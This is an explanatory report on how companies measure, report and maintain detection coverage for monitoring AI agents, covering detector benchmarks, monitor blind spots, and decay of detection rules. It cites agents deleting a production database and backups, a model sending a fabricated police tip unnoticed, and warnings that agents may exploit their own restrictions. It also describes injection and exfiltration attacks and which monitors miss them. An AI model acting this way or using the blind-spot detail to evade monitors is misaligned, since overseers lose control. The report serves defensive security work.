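King and colleagues scored ten detectors on each of 12 kinds of attack, and the results depended heavily on which logs the detectors used. In one kind, a tampered tool reads a credential and copies it into a log file, and neither step appears in the agent's transcript. Detectors that used only the prompt, the tool descriptions and the transcript had an average AUROC of 0.586, while those that used system events scored 0.976. For an attack that only manipulated retrieved text, the first group scored higher, at 0.906 compared with 0.703. Detectors that used both sources scored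 at least 0.83 on every kind of attack. Some of these scores are uncertain, since one kind had only 11 successful attacks.

### The same detector on another benchmark

ADR caught all 38 attacks on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, which gives an interval of 91–100% for the detection rate. Those attacks are all instructions hidden in outside material such as emails, web pages and tool results. Uber's benchmark also includes techniques such as imitation tools and excessive permissions, so the two results measure different things.

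| Detector | Recall on Uber's benchmark | Recall on AgentDojo | False alarms on AgentDojo (55 harmless tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 67% | 100% | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 40% | 84% | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 21% | 71% | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 19% | 97% | 21 |

Every detector did better on AgentDojo. A vendor or critic could truthfully report LlamaFirewall's recall as either 97% or 19%, depending on which test they cited.

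ADR's false-positive rate also differed, with three false alarms on AgentDojo's 55 harmless tasks (5.5%, with an interval of 2–15%) and none on Uber's 260. If the underlying rate were the same on both, there would be about a one in 200 chance that all three would fall among the 55. The rate therefore almost certainly depends on the kind of task, so a company can't assume that a rate measured on someone else's benchmark will apply to its own tasks.

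### From benchmark to deployment

ADR raised no false alarms on a benchmark, but in production Uber's analysts labelled 49% of its alerts false. The two results are compatible because 49% is a share of alerts, not of harmless sessions. If ADR raised 20 alerts a day (an invented number), about ten would be false. Out of some 10,000 daily sessions, that is a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. A detector with that rate would have a 77% chance of raising no false alarms on 260 tasks.

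Attacks are also much rarer in production than in the benchmark, and harmless sessions can be harder to judge. The problems that analysts confirmed in production were mostly exposed credentials, while the benchmark's attacks are spread over 17 techniques.

Li and colleagues also argue that the harmless sessions ADR passed to a person as a precaution aren't false positives under the benchmark's definition. That is a fair defence of the model's judgement, but each of those sessions still takes an analyst's time.

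Planted attacks can provide some evidence about recall in a live system. In an internal exercise at Uber, an attacker added a custom tool to an assistant and told the agent to run a malicious command, claiming it was a sandbox test. In another, a malicious email created a work ticket with hidden instructions, and those instructions led an agent to read configuration files and send out credentials. ADR detected both attacks, but two detections out of two are compatible with a true recall as low as 34%, so Uber would need many more exercises to estimate recall this way.

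### AEGIS and its 100% detection rate

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 100% detection rate for AEGIS, a system that monitors agents on supercomputing clusters. Each agent has a profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools its task requires, and limits how much data the agent can send. A sensor on each machine records the agent's system calls and sends a signed summary to a central verifier every second. The verifier compares the summary with the profile and checks whether one agent reads a file that another has just written. It can slow, suspend or end an agent's job.

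The 100% covers four attacks:

- instructions hidden in shared data files
- instructions left in a temporary folder that several users share
- a compromised tool
- two agents that work together to smuggle data out

AEGIS detected each of the four attacks in all three trials on real hardware. If each attack counts once, the confidence interval for the detection rate is 51–100%. Counting the 12 trials separately would raise the lower end to 76%, but repeating a scripted attack against fixed rules adds little new information.

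The median detection time was about half a second, mainly because the researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting window. With a ten-second window, the median was five seconds. The attacks sent out 50 to 519 bytes before detection, which is enough for a password or an access key.

In a separate scripted test, Li, Niu and colleagues confirmed that all four attacks succeeded and then removed AEGIS's detection mechanisms one at a time.

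| Mechanisms in use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| All four | 4 of 4 |
| All except data-volume limits | 3 of 4 |
| All except sensitive-file checks | 3 of 4 |
| All except checks across agents | 3 of 4 |
| All except known injection patterns | 3 of 4 |
| Only a basic list of permitted file paths | 0 of 4 |

The test is good evidence that every mechanism contributes. But it also shows that only one mechanism could catch each attack, so an attacker who evaded that mechanism would have gone undetected. There was some redundancy on the real hardware, because the compromised tool broke several rules at once.

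A test set with one attack per mechanism can confirm that the mechanisms work, but it can't estimate recall on attacks the designers did not anticipate. Adding an attack that required a fifth mechanism would have lowered the result to 80%. The result also depends on AEGIS's optional check for known injection patterns, which is off by default. Without that check, AEGIS detected 75% of the attacks in the scripted test.

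AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 7% per action. The actions came from only six workflows, and if each workflow is treated as one independent test, as many as 39% of workflows could cause a false alarm.

### Anomaly detection and normal behaviour

Some detectors look for departures from an agent's recorded normal behaviour, called a baseline, instead of known signs of attack. They could in principle detect an attack that nobody has listed, but to build or test them, a company needs to know what normal behaviour looks like.

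*Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports a November survey in which 46% of security professionals said they could not establish safe baselines for agents. IT Brew gives 43.6% for the same survey, which covered 525 people at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective at this.

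The security company Abnormal AI, which published the survey, sells products for monitoring agents and lists the survey alongside them on its *News & Press* page. The answers are self-assessments, and some are hard to reconcile. IT Brew reports that 87% of respondents said baselining was mostly or fully in operation at their organisations, while Help Net Security reports that only about half maintained baselines for agents. The survey is better evidence that the problem is common than of its exact size.

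An agent chooses its own steps, so it may open a system that the person who assigned the task never uses. An analyst can't judge whether that is suspicious without knowing the assignment and whose permissions the agent used. One security chief in the survey described AI activity that lasted only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A team might see the network traffic from such an agent without being able to tell which agent produced it. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* cites another survey, commissioned by Aembit, in which 68% of organisations could not accurately tell agent activity from human activity, which makes it hard to establish a reliable baseline for either.

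The invented support agent is an easier case than Uber's coding agents because its job is narrow, so a request for a second customer's invoice would stand out. The company would still have to test its baseline on unusual but harmless periods, such as a product recall, when customers ask for things they have never asked for before. It should also check the sessions it builds the baseline from, because if the agent's memory already contained an attacker's instruction, the resulting emails would count as normal.

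Even an accurate anomaly alert may come too late to prevent harm. Just over half of respondents to Abnormal AI's survey said their organisations typically needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve a behavioural anomaly of any kind. In the invented timeline, the support agent sends the stolen invoice 20 seconds after it reads the ticket.

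## Writing a coverage statement that includes the limits

Most people who rely on a coverage figure never see the tests behind it. A manager deciding whether the invented support agent may issue refunds, for example, usually gets one number or a short summary. These readers can learn from a coverage statement what the monitoring detected in tests, under which conditions, and what it will probably miss.

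Security teams have no agreed format for a coverage statement. In Security Boulevard's *What Does MITRE ATT&CK Coverage Really Mean?*, Jon Baker writes that the field still lacks a shared definition of "covered". Baker oversaw MITRE's product evaluations before he joined AttackIQ, which sells security testing. He advises buyers to ask a vendor which techniques it covers and why it chose them, on which platforms it covers them, and how and when it last tested them. They should also ask whether "covered" means that the product detects, alerts, blocks or only logs.

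### What a reader needs

A coverage statement for an AI agent needs at least eight items. The right-hand column gives a reason for each, mostly from the cases described earlier.

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Agent, model and tools, with versions | Leong's memory rule flagged at least 76% of harmless sessions with some models and none with others |
| Attack list and its date | Rules for every technique in the November 2025 release of ATLAS address only 74% of a later count |
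| Logs that the rules need | A log can stop arriving while the coverage chart stays the same |
| Results for each attack class, with counts | AgentSpy's 78% recall combined perfect detection in four categories with none in a fifth |
| False alarms, and the harmless tasks used to count them | Uber's detector raised none on 260 tasks in one benchmark and three on 55 in another |
| Time from attack to alert | Uber's average of 18.5 seconds per task leaves out the wait for hourly data collection |
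| Known blind spots | Readers may assume that the monitoring detects any attack the statement leaves out |
| Tests that nobody ran | An untested rule looks the same as a working one |

Counts matter because a perfect score on five attacks is much weaker evidence than a perfect score on 100.

A coverage statement should report false alarms and missed attacks together. SpecterOps' *Detection Spectrum* (2020) describes a rule that looks for the name of one password-stealing tool, Invoke-Kerberoast. The rule causes almost no false alarms but misses every other tool for the same attack, so reporting only its false alarms would make it look excellent.

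### Rewriting "83% coverage"

Suppose the support company's first draft reads, "Our monitoring covers 83% of attacks on the support agent." The 83% comes from its map, where 10 of 12 attack classes have a rule. A fuller statement (the company, date and version number are invented) could read as follows.

> **Detection coverage, support agent 3.1, 1 December 2026.** Our attack list of 1 November has 12 classes with 30 known implementations. In tests on an isolated copy of the agent, our rules raised an alert for 9 of the 30. Rules for four classes worked with tolerable false alarms: document theft (1 of 3 implementations), theft of passwords and keys (2 of 3), malicious scripts (2 of 3) and altered tools (1 of 2). Rules for injected instructions (2 of 4) and searches for valuable documents (1 of 2) worked but raised too many false alarms. We have not tested our rules for file deletion and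 phishing. We lack the logs to detect memory poisoning or an attack spreading to the billing agent. We have no rule for attacks that exhaust the agent's budget, and we cannot observe attackers' preparation outside our systems. These results depend on complete mail, gateway and operating-system logs. We have not measured recall, the false-positive rate or the time from attack to alert. The agent can email a stolen document 20 seconds after reading a malicious ticket, so an alert may come too late. We excluded attacks that need a web browser, because the agent has none.

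The new version starts with alerts that fired in a test, whereas the 83% counted rules that someone had written. It gives "9 of the 30" instead of a percentage because many readers would mistake 30% for recall.

Listing results by class lets readers find the attack that concerns them. A customer worried about its invoices can see that the rules detect only one of three known ways to steal them. The statement also lists the two noisy classes separately, since analysts may overlook a real alert among many false ones.

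The third paragraph separates the reasons for the gaps, because each needs a different remedy. It doesn't count the untested rules as coverage, since Baker recommends treating coverage that nobody has tested recently as unknown.

The last paragraph gives the conditions under which the results hold. For example, the result for document theft no longer holds if the mail log fails. The company also admits what it has not measured, so the reader knows what to ask for next. "Tolerable" and "too many" are analysts' judgements, and the company should replace them with the number of false alarms per 10,000 sessions. Because the statement excludes browser use, a reader can notice when the company later gives the agent a browser.

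Disclosing these limits puts a vendor at a commercial disadvantage, because a competitor that advertises 83% will look safer to a hurried buyer. Buyers can reduce this disadvantage by requiring every vendor to disclose the same items.

### Why "no attacks detected" says little

The company might want to add that it detected no attacks last month, but this is reassuring only if the monitoring would probably have detected an attack. If recall is r and n attacks are independent, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 30% recall, the monitoring would miss all five of five attacks about 17% of the time, and all eight of eight about 6% of the time. With 80% recall, it would miss both of two attacks only 4% of the time.

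Bayes' rule shows how far a quiet month should change a reader's mind. Let p be the probability, before looking at the alerts, that one attack took place. After a month without an alert, the probability becomes:

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 20%. With a recall of 95%, the probability of an attack falls to about 1%, but with a recall of 30% it falls only to 15%. For memory poisoning, which the support company cannot detect at all, it stays at 20% no matter how many quiet months go by. If the company doesn't know its recall, it can't say where in that range the probability lies.

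The independence assumption can also make a lack of alerts look more informative than it is. An attacker who has found one undetected method will probably use it again, so the tenth theft may be no easier to notice than the first.

A claim of "no attacks detected" should include the period searched and how long the logs are kept, because incidents can stay hidden for months. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 and that nobody noticed for 72 days. No outside attacker was involved, but a report written in September would still have missed the incident. The article, written by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, adds that many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so the evidence may be gone by the time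 someone asks for it.

### Claims of 100%

Baker's first question about a claim of 100% coverage is "100% of what, exactly?" ATT&CK contains only publicly reported behaviour from real attacks. A product that detected every technique in it could still miss methods that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has yet seen in use.

Baker also thinks 100% is the wrong goal, because a company that tries to detect everything will overwhelm its analysts. For example, one technique in MITRE's product tests is looking through files and folders. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* suggests that a security team may prefer a product that only records this activity.

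A rule may detect only one variant of a technique, so Forrester's *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework Is Not A Bingo Card* suggests claiming only that a company can detect a particular tool used by a particular attacker group known to target its industry.

Vendors can reasonably defend a 100% score if their product detected every step of a published test. The score is accurate for that test, buyers can look up the steps, and competing products faced the same ones. Testers also have good reasons to leave out some attacks. Baker notes that some techniques require physical access and others could destroy data.

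The defence holds as long as the scope is stated with the number. "AEGIS detected all four attacks in our test" is accurate, but it does not show that AEGIS detects 100% of attacks. In practice, the scope is often left out. The description of AttackIQ's *What Does MITRE ATT&CK Coverage Really Mean?*, a webinar by Baker and William Booth, a former general manager of MITRE's evaluations, calls coverage claims often vague, inconsistent and not comparable. Both men now work for a company that profits when customers distrust untested claims, but a buyer can check the criticism by asking any vendor for the list its percentage is based on.

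### Templates with a field for blind spots

Engineers can most easily record a rule's blind spots while writing it. Palantir's *Alerting and Detection Strategies Framework* (2017) is a public template for doing so. Palantir, a data-analysis company, developed it because rules went into use without documentation or review, and some had such a poor reputation that analysts lost interest in their alerts. An engineer now must complete nine sections before a rule goes live, including the rule's goal, its known false positives, a way to test it, and "Blind Spots and Assumptions".

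One of Palantir's examples is a rule that detects malware checking whether a Mac has Little Snitch, a firewall program. The rule assumes that the monitoring software is running, that it records new processes, that its logs reach the search system, and that attackers look for Little Snitch. It has a blind spot wherever one of these assumptions can fail, so it will miss an attacker who disables the monitoring software, disguises the search, or checks without starting a new process.

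The support company could fill in the same section for its rule on email recipients. That rule assumes that the harness records the customer's address, that the invoice is sent by email, and that the customer on the ticket has a right to see the invoice.

Palantir's template can't supply a whole coverage statement because it only documents rules. Attacks that exhaust the agent's budget have no rule, so they appear only on the coverage map. The template also requires just one successful test per rule, which shows that the rule can fire but doesn't show how many implementations of the attack it detects.

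### What governments advise companies to log

A reviewer can compare the logs listed in a coverage statement with official advice. ASD and its partner agencies recommend monitoring prompts, tool calls, memory interactions, internal reasoning, decisions, actions, and changes to identities and privileges. They also recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to the logs, and using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

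The agencies acknowledge that monitoring agents is hard, because long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs and tools may operate outside the system's monitoring boundary. A coverage statement should therefore list any tools whose actions the company cannot record. ASD's guidance does not set a format for reporting how much a company detects.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agentic AI on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will eventually replace (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* lists the records the NCSC recommends keeping: the agent's transcripts and traces, access logs, proxy activity and network traffic. The NCSC also recommends that companies be able to search these records in near real time and afterwards, and that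 they make the records tamper-proof where possible.

In October, three US agencies, including the standards agency NIST, published ten practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend monitoring the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. They also recommend attacking the monitors in tests and recording the risk that remains after an incident.

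These practices are incomplete for a company with a support agent. The agencies' definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, the main threat to such an agent. The TechRadar article also criticises the practices for leaving out identity records, such as logs of account and access token use. That criticism is persuasive, because a hijacked agent normally can't edit identity logs.

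Other companies hold some of the necessary records. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop called for contracts that guarantee evidence, audit rights and notice of incidents. If the support company rents its model, its coverage statement should list the records that only the provider holds and indicate whether the contract gives access to them.

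### Protection where monitoring fails

A blind spot is less serious if something else prevents the attack or limits the damage. Baker argues that a company that is very good at stopping attackers from moving between systems may not need to detect every technique that depends on such movement. The table pairs each type of blind spot with a measure suited to it.

| Blind spot | Example for the support agent | Measure | Remaining weakness |
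|---|---|---|---|
| The attack leaves no trace in time | An attacker perfects a malicious ticket elsewhere | Fewer permissions: the agent can open only documents that belong to the customer on the ticket | An attacker may impersonate that customer |
| The attack looks like normal work | The agent emails an invoice to a supposed accountant | Approval: an employee confirms the new address | Employees may approve requests without reading them |
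| Nobody logs what a script does | A script uploads an invoice | Isolation: scripts can connect only to listed hosts | An attacker may misuse a listed host |
| Another company runs the tool | A scheduling tool copies customer data | Checks before installation: the company verifies the source and tries the tool with fake data | The tool may change later |
| The alert comes too late | The agent deletes files | Recovery: the company keeps backups that the agent can't reach | Backups can't undo a leak |

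For invoice theft, limiting permissions is probably the best choice. If the document store blocks access to another customer's invoice, the agent can't email it to a stranger, send it in a reply or upload it with a script. The store has to check each request and take the customer's identity from the ticket system, not the agent, because a hijacked agent could supply a false one.

Similar limits can help with memory poisoning. If the company keeps a separate memory for each customer, an instruction saved from one customer's ticket can't enter another customer's session. The attacker could still plant false information in their own customer record.

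Approval is harder to sustain. If the support agent sent one email in each of its 10,000 monthly sessions and each check took a minute, approvals would take about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* reports that a US customs official wanted a person always in the loop, while an Agriculture Department official doubted that his department had the staff for it. ASD recommends reserving approval for high-impact actions and having the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions qualify. The support company could require approval only for emails that send a document to a new address.

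Recovery needs protection too. In May 2026, an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database together with its backups. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that, according to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. Backups out of the agent's reach would have saved the data, whereas a detection rule might only have recorded the deletion.

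These measures need tests and dates, as rules do. Turner reports the NCSC's warning that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in their own restrictions, so a company can't assume an isolated environment works because someone once configured it. A statement should also keep prevention separate from detection. If the document store blocks a theft and nobody receives an alert, the company has prevented the attack without learning of the attempt.

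### Whether to publish the blind spots

A list of undetected attacks could help an attacker choose one. Palantir's engineers acknowledged that publishing internal rules raises security concerns, but hoped that it would help other defenders and make attacks harder. Exact details, such as the number of downloads that triggers an alert, are the most serious concern because an attacker who knows that number can stay just below it.

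Companies can deal with this by giving different readers different amounts of detail.

| Reader | Suitable detail |
|---|---|
| Security engineers and internal auditors | Rule text, thresholds and every undetected implementation |
| Customers and outside auditors, under a confidentiality agreement | Results and gaps for each attack class, and the measures that compensate for them |
| The public | Scope, date, what the figures count, and the general types of gap |

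In its public version, the support company might write, "Our monitoring does not detect every known way of stealing documents through the agent, so we limit the agent to the documents of the customer it is serving." An attacker learns little from this, and customers still learn that they shouldn't rely on monitoring alone.

Under the US practices, organisations similarly respond to incidents by sharing timelines and transcripts with the affected parties, reporting to government agencies, and giving the public details where appropriate.

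Secrecy also protects less than it seems to. Attackers can experiment on similar agents of their own and may find a weakness before the public does. In the Cline case, the attacker used the flaw while Adnan Khan's warning to the company was still private, and Cline removed the vulnerable agent only after Khan went public.

A company may reasonably delay publishing the details of a coverage gap it is about to close. It has a much weaker case for hiding the gap's existence from customers whose data is at risk, because they need to know about it to decide what to share with the agent.

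### A reviewer's checklist

1. Recalculate the headline figure from the results for each class, and write down what it counts.
2. Read the list of excluded attacks before the results. Check that each reason still holds.
3. Compare the agent, model and tools in the statement with those now in use.
4. Choose one attack class and ask for its test record, including proof that the attack worked, the rule that fired and the time of the alert.
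5. Ask how many harmless sessions the team used to count false alarms, and whether they resembled real work.
6. Choose one required log and search it for an event from today. Ask what happens if it stops. The US practices recommend a shutdown policy for monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.
7. For each blind spot, ask which other measure limits the harm and when someone last tested it.
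8. If the company reports no attacks, ask for its recall, the period it searched and how long it keeps the logs.
9. Find out whether anyone outside the monitoring team has checked the results.
10. Ask who accepted the remaining risk, and whether that person saw the blind spots or only the percentage.

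## How coverage decays after it is measured

The support company's coverage statement describes its monitoring on 1 December 2026. Later changes to the logs, the rules, the agent or the company can make the statement false. Rules in particular keep changing. In *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, Long and Evans (2026) traced 6,859 rules from Sigma and from Splunk's public collection, and found that maintainers had changed the detection logic of about 56% of them. Of the rules with at least three years of history, just over 30% were edited more than two years after they were written.

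| What changes | How it shows | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| A log field gets a new name or disappears | The rule stops raising alerts, with no error message | A planted event that must raise an alert |
| A new tool or model version behaves differently | Alert numbers shift after an update | The attack and harmless tests, rerun before release |
| Engineers add exceptions to a noisy rule | The rule raises fewer alerts, which looks like an improvement | Every attack the rule used to detect, rerun after each exception |
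| New agents appear outside the inventory | Unlisted programs connect to model providers | A regular search for agents, compared with the inventory |
| Alerts outgrow the staff who read them | Alerts wait longer, or analysts close them unread | The time analysts take to respond to a planted alert |

### Renamed fields and new versions

Field names for agent logs are still changing. OpenTelemetry has replaced `gen_ai.system`, which names the model's provider, with `gen_ai.provider.name`. It has also removed `gen_ai.prompt` without replacing it. The database vendor Greptime (2026) calls version 1.37 the turning point because it replaced separate events for each message with three combined fields.

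A rule that searches `gen_ai.prompt` for injected instructions would find nothing in records in the new format. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations*, software that switches to the new format should stop producing the old one, so changing one setting could suddenly disable the rule.

*CSTS* (2026) proposes translating all telemetry into one stable format before detectors use it, so that a renamed field has to be fixed in only one place. The translation can break too, so the company should plant its test event in the agent's own activity, not in the search system. The test then covers every step from the agent to the alert.

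Edits to a rule can introduce faults as well. Long and Evans describe a Splunk rule that looks for someone creating an Amazon cloud access key for another user. One edit reversed the rule's condition, and another left a stray word in the search. Maintainers soon corrected both, but testing every change would probably have caught them before release.

A correct rule can still fail if the search system runs it too slowly. eSecurity Planet's *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* covers attacks that Picus, a security testing vendor, simulated on its customers' conventional systems. Those systems logged 58% of the attacks but raised alerts for only 14%. Performance problems caused 49% of rule failures, up from 24% a year earlier, and log collection problems caused 41%.

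A new model or tool can change the false-positive rate even when the detection rules stay the same, as happened when Leong gave GPT-4.1 a different memory tool. A new model might also carry out an attack that the old one refused.

### Exceptions added to quiet a rule

When a rule raises too many false alarms, engineers often add an exception, a condition under which the rule does not fire. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) measured what happens to exceptions afterwards in one repository, SigmaHQ, from December 2016 to April 2026, using rule histories that Long and Evans had prepared. Detection logic changed 8,234 times across 2,355 rules.

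Before and after each change to a rule, a program counted the rule's exception conditions, the values listed in them, and the conditions that select suspicious records. It recorded a new exception if the number of exception conditions or listed values rose and the number of selecting conditions did not. The last requirement leaves out edits that widen a rule and add an exception to make the wider version usable.

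Counting the values listed in a rule reveals new exceptions that a comparison of rule structure would miss. One edit added the Windows program taskhostw.exe to the exceptions of a rule that detects password theft from memory. The rule's structure stayed the same, but the rule no longer raised an alert when that program read the memory. About 31% of the new exceptions took this form.

Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions ever changed, 481 (86%) ended up narrower and 37 wider. Most exceptions also lasted:

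| Time since the exception was added | Estimated share still in force |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 96.6% |
| 6 months | 93.3% |
| 1 year | 89.9% |
| 3 years | 86.7% |

These estimates use the Kaplan–Meier method, which accounts for exceptions still in force when the data end. Averaging only completed lifetimes would leave those out and make exceptions look shorter-lived than they are.

To check the program, one author labelled 120 changes by hand without seeing its verdicts. Of the changes the program had called new exceptions, the author could judge 58 and agreed on 48 (83%). At that rate, about 280 of the 1,642 new exceptions are errors. The author could not decide 27 of the 120 cases, and nobody else labelled them, so the counts are approximate. The three-year figure is probably too low, because when a different exception is removed from the same rule, the program counts the one it is following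 as removed.

Dhananjeyan and U also asked whether maintainers withdraw an exception sooner when its rule is the only one covering an ATT&CK technique. They found no sign of this. Of 71 exceptions on such rules, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on rules whose techniques were also covered by other rules. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time (p = 0.49).

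They conclude that nothing in the process accounts for the consequences of an exception. That is stronger than the data allow, because maintainers withdrew only eight of the 71. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that this group's true removal rate could be anywhere from 40% to 160% of the other group's. The result also depends on technique labels, which are unreliable. Still, it gives a company good reason not to assume that engineers will revisit the riskiest exceptions unprompted.

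Dhananjeyan and U suggest that exceptions last because analysts usually reconsider a rule when it fires, and an exception removes the alerts that would prompt them to do so. In the study, 76% of removals came within a year, which is consistent with this explanation, but the study did not test it.

### The case for exceptions

A rule also fails if it produces more alerts than analysts can handle. Dhananjeyan and U cite a security team that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were real attacks and 49% were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business reason. Adding an exception to the rule is often better than the other remedies. Deleting the rule loses all its coverage, lowering its severity leaves the same number of alerts, and rewriting it may be impossible if attacks and ordinary work look the same in the records.

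How much an exception weakens detection depends on whether an attacker can deliberately meet its conditions. Any program could match 64% of the file paths in the exceptions by using the right filename, while matching 33% required permission to write to a protected folder. Dhananjeyan and U recommend starting a review with the 12% that are both broad and easy to meet, and leaving alone the 18% that are narrow and hard to meet.

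The same test works for the support agent's rule on email recipients. Exempting one accountant's verified address reduces coverage only slightly, but exempting every address that contains the word "accounts" would let an attacker avoid the rule by registering such an address.

An exception can also remain unchanged despite a plan to improve it. One Sigma rule detects programs that load a Windows backup component, as ransomware may do before encrypting files. In October 2022, its maintainers excluded everything in the "Program Files" folders and left a comment in which they asked users to substitute the exact applications they run. The exclusion was unchanged three and a half years later, and anyone who downloads the rule also gets the exclusion.

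SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations, so a company that tunes rules for itself may add or remove exceptions at a different rate. The remedies take little effort in either case. Each exception can have a review date, and the person approving the exception can check how broad it is and whether another rule covers the same attack.

### More alerts than staff can read

The number of alerts can grow beyond what the staff can review, even if the detection rules work as well as before. Suppose the support agent's traffic rises from 10,000 to 100,000 sessions a month while the false-positive rate stays at 1%. False alarms then rise from about 100 to 1,000 a month. If each takes 15 minutes to review, the work grows from 25 hours a month to 250, which is more than one analyst can do.

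Retesting the rules would not reveal this problem, because recall and the false-positive rate have not changed. The company has to track how long alerts wait and occasionally plant a test alert without warning the analysts.

### Agents outside the inventory

A company can monitor only the agents it knows about, and employees can install or write others. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, built an open-source program, Agent Detector, that searches Windows computers for unapproved agents. Their taxonomy has nine classes:

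- command-line coding agents
- desktop agents
- code editors built around AI
- AI assistants inside other code editors
- programs that run models locally
- agentic browsers and browser extensions
- frameworks for building agents
- home-made agents
- supporting infrastructure, such as MCP servers

The detector combines six kinds of evidence. A commercial agent on the test computer left all six, but a short homemade script left only two.

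| Evidence | Claude Code | Home-made Python agent |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity | A recognised install path | None beyond Python itself |
| Running processes | Starts command shells | Starts a command shell |
| Network | Connects to Anthropic's addresses | Connects to Anthropic's addresses |
| Installation | Editor extension and software package | None |
| Configuration | Folders in the user's profile | None |
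| History | Recent activity in a project folder | None |

For agents without a product name, the main rule matches programs that both connect to a known model service and start a command shell. It requires both signs because chat programs connect to a model without acting on the computer, and ordinary developer tools start shells while downloading files.

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on five runs each of 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads. Three of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as an agent but contacted a service unrelated to AI. The table counts a detection if it occurred in most of the runs.

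| Detector | Agents detected (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with a connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both rules that ignored the service's identity flagged all three twins. Agent Detector's score of 12 out of 12 overstates its reliability. It found two of the agents in only three of five runs, and with administrator rights it found 11 of the 12. Canale and Soulis had also corrected the detector after earlier runs of the same test, and they scanned within seconds of starting each agent. Even without those advantages, a perfect score on 12 agents would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

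In separate tests, the detector missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary server, one that ran for only five seconds, and one inside Windows' built-in Linux system. In 40 scans at random times, it detected an intermittently connected agent 15 times.

Some model providers share network addresses with unrelated services, so the detector has to identify connections to them using Windows' temporary record of recently looked-up names. After 295 seconds, it could not identify any of these connections. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that kept one such connection open.

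More scans help with some of these misses. If each scan has a 15 in 40 chance of detecting the intermittent agent, eight independent scans while it is working would all miss it about 2% of the time. But no number of scans would reveal the agent inside the Linux system.

The detector's coverage decays too. Its catalogue lists 39 tools and 184 addresses or address ranges of AI services, and vendors keep changing both. For example, the detector wrongly reported traces of one GitHub Copilot tool after another Copilot product began using the same folder. Canale and Soulis recommend retesting on each Windows release and treating it as a warning when a computer sends no scan report for a day.

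### The share of agents that are monitored

A coverage figure should be reported with the number of agents it applies to. Suppose a company runs 30 agents, monitors ten, and detects 80% of attacks on those ten. If attacks are spread evenly over all 30, the company detects about 27% of them (10/30 × 80%).

The company may not know that it has 30 agents. If its inventory lists 12, it will believe it monitors 83% of its agents and detects 67% of attacks. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's estimate that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI. The vendor studied its own customers, so the estimate may not apply elsewhere, but a gap of that size would matter more than most improvements to a detection rule.

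Nobody can be sure how many agents there are, so a coverage statement should use wording such as "10 of the 12 agents we know of" and include the date and method of the last search. It should also list the data the unmonitored agents can reach, because a script that reads public web pages matters less than one with access to invoices.

### A schedule for the support agent

The company can schedule each test according to the change that might make its result outdated. No study has established the best intervals, so the ones in this hypothetical schedule are starting points.

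| When | What the company runs |
|---|---|
| A rule or exception changes | Every attack that the rule used to detect, and its harmless tasks |
| The model, harness, a tool or a log format changes | All attack and harmless tests, before release |
| Every day | One harmless planted event for each required log, and a check that the necessary fields are filled |
| Every week | A count of unread alerts and the age of the oldest |
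| Every month | A search for new agents, a check for new attacks in the catalogues, and one unannounced planted alert |
| Every three months | All 30 known implementations, including those the rules missed, and every exception due for review |

Detection can stay the same when a catalogue gets a new version. In April 2026, SigmaHQ relabelled its rules for version 19 of ATT&CK, which renamed the tactic "Defense Evasion" to "Stealth" and split off another tactic. Dhananjeyan and U point out that an analysis based on tactic names would no longer work after this change. The company should therefore check whether an update adds an attack or only renames one.

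A failed log invalidates only the results that depend on it, but a new model could affect every row. The company could print the conditions at the top of the statement:

> **This statement is valid for support agent 3.1 until 1 March 2027.** It expires earlier if we change the model or harness, give the agent a new tool or wider permissions, or discover an attack that our monitoring should have detected but missed. If a required log fails for more than a day, or a rule fails a retest, we will mark the affected results as unknown until we repeat the tests.
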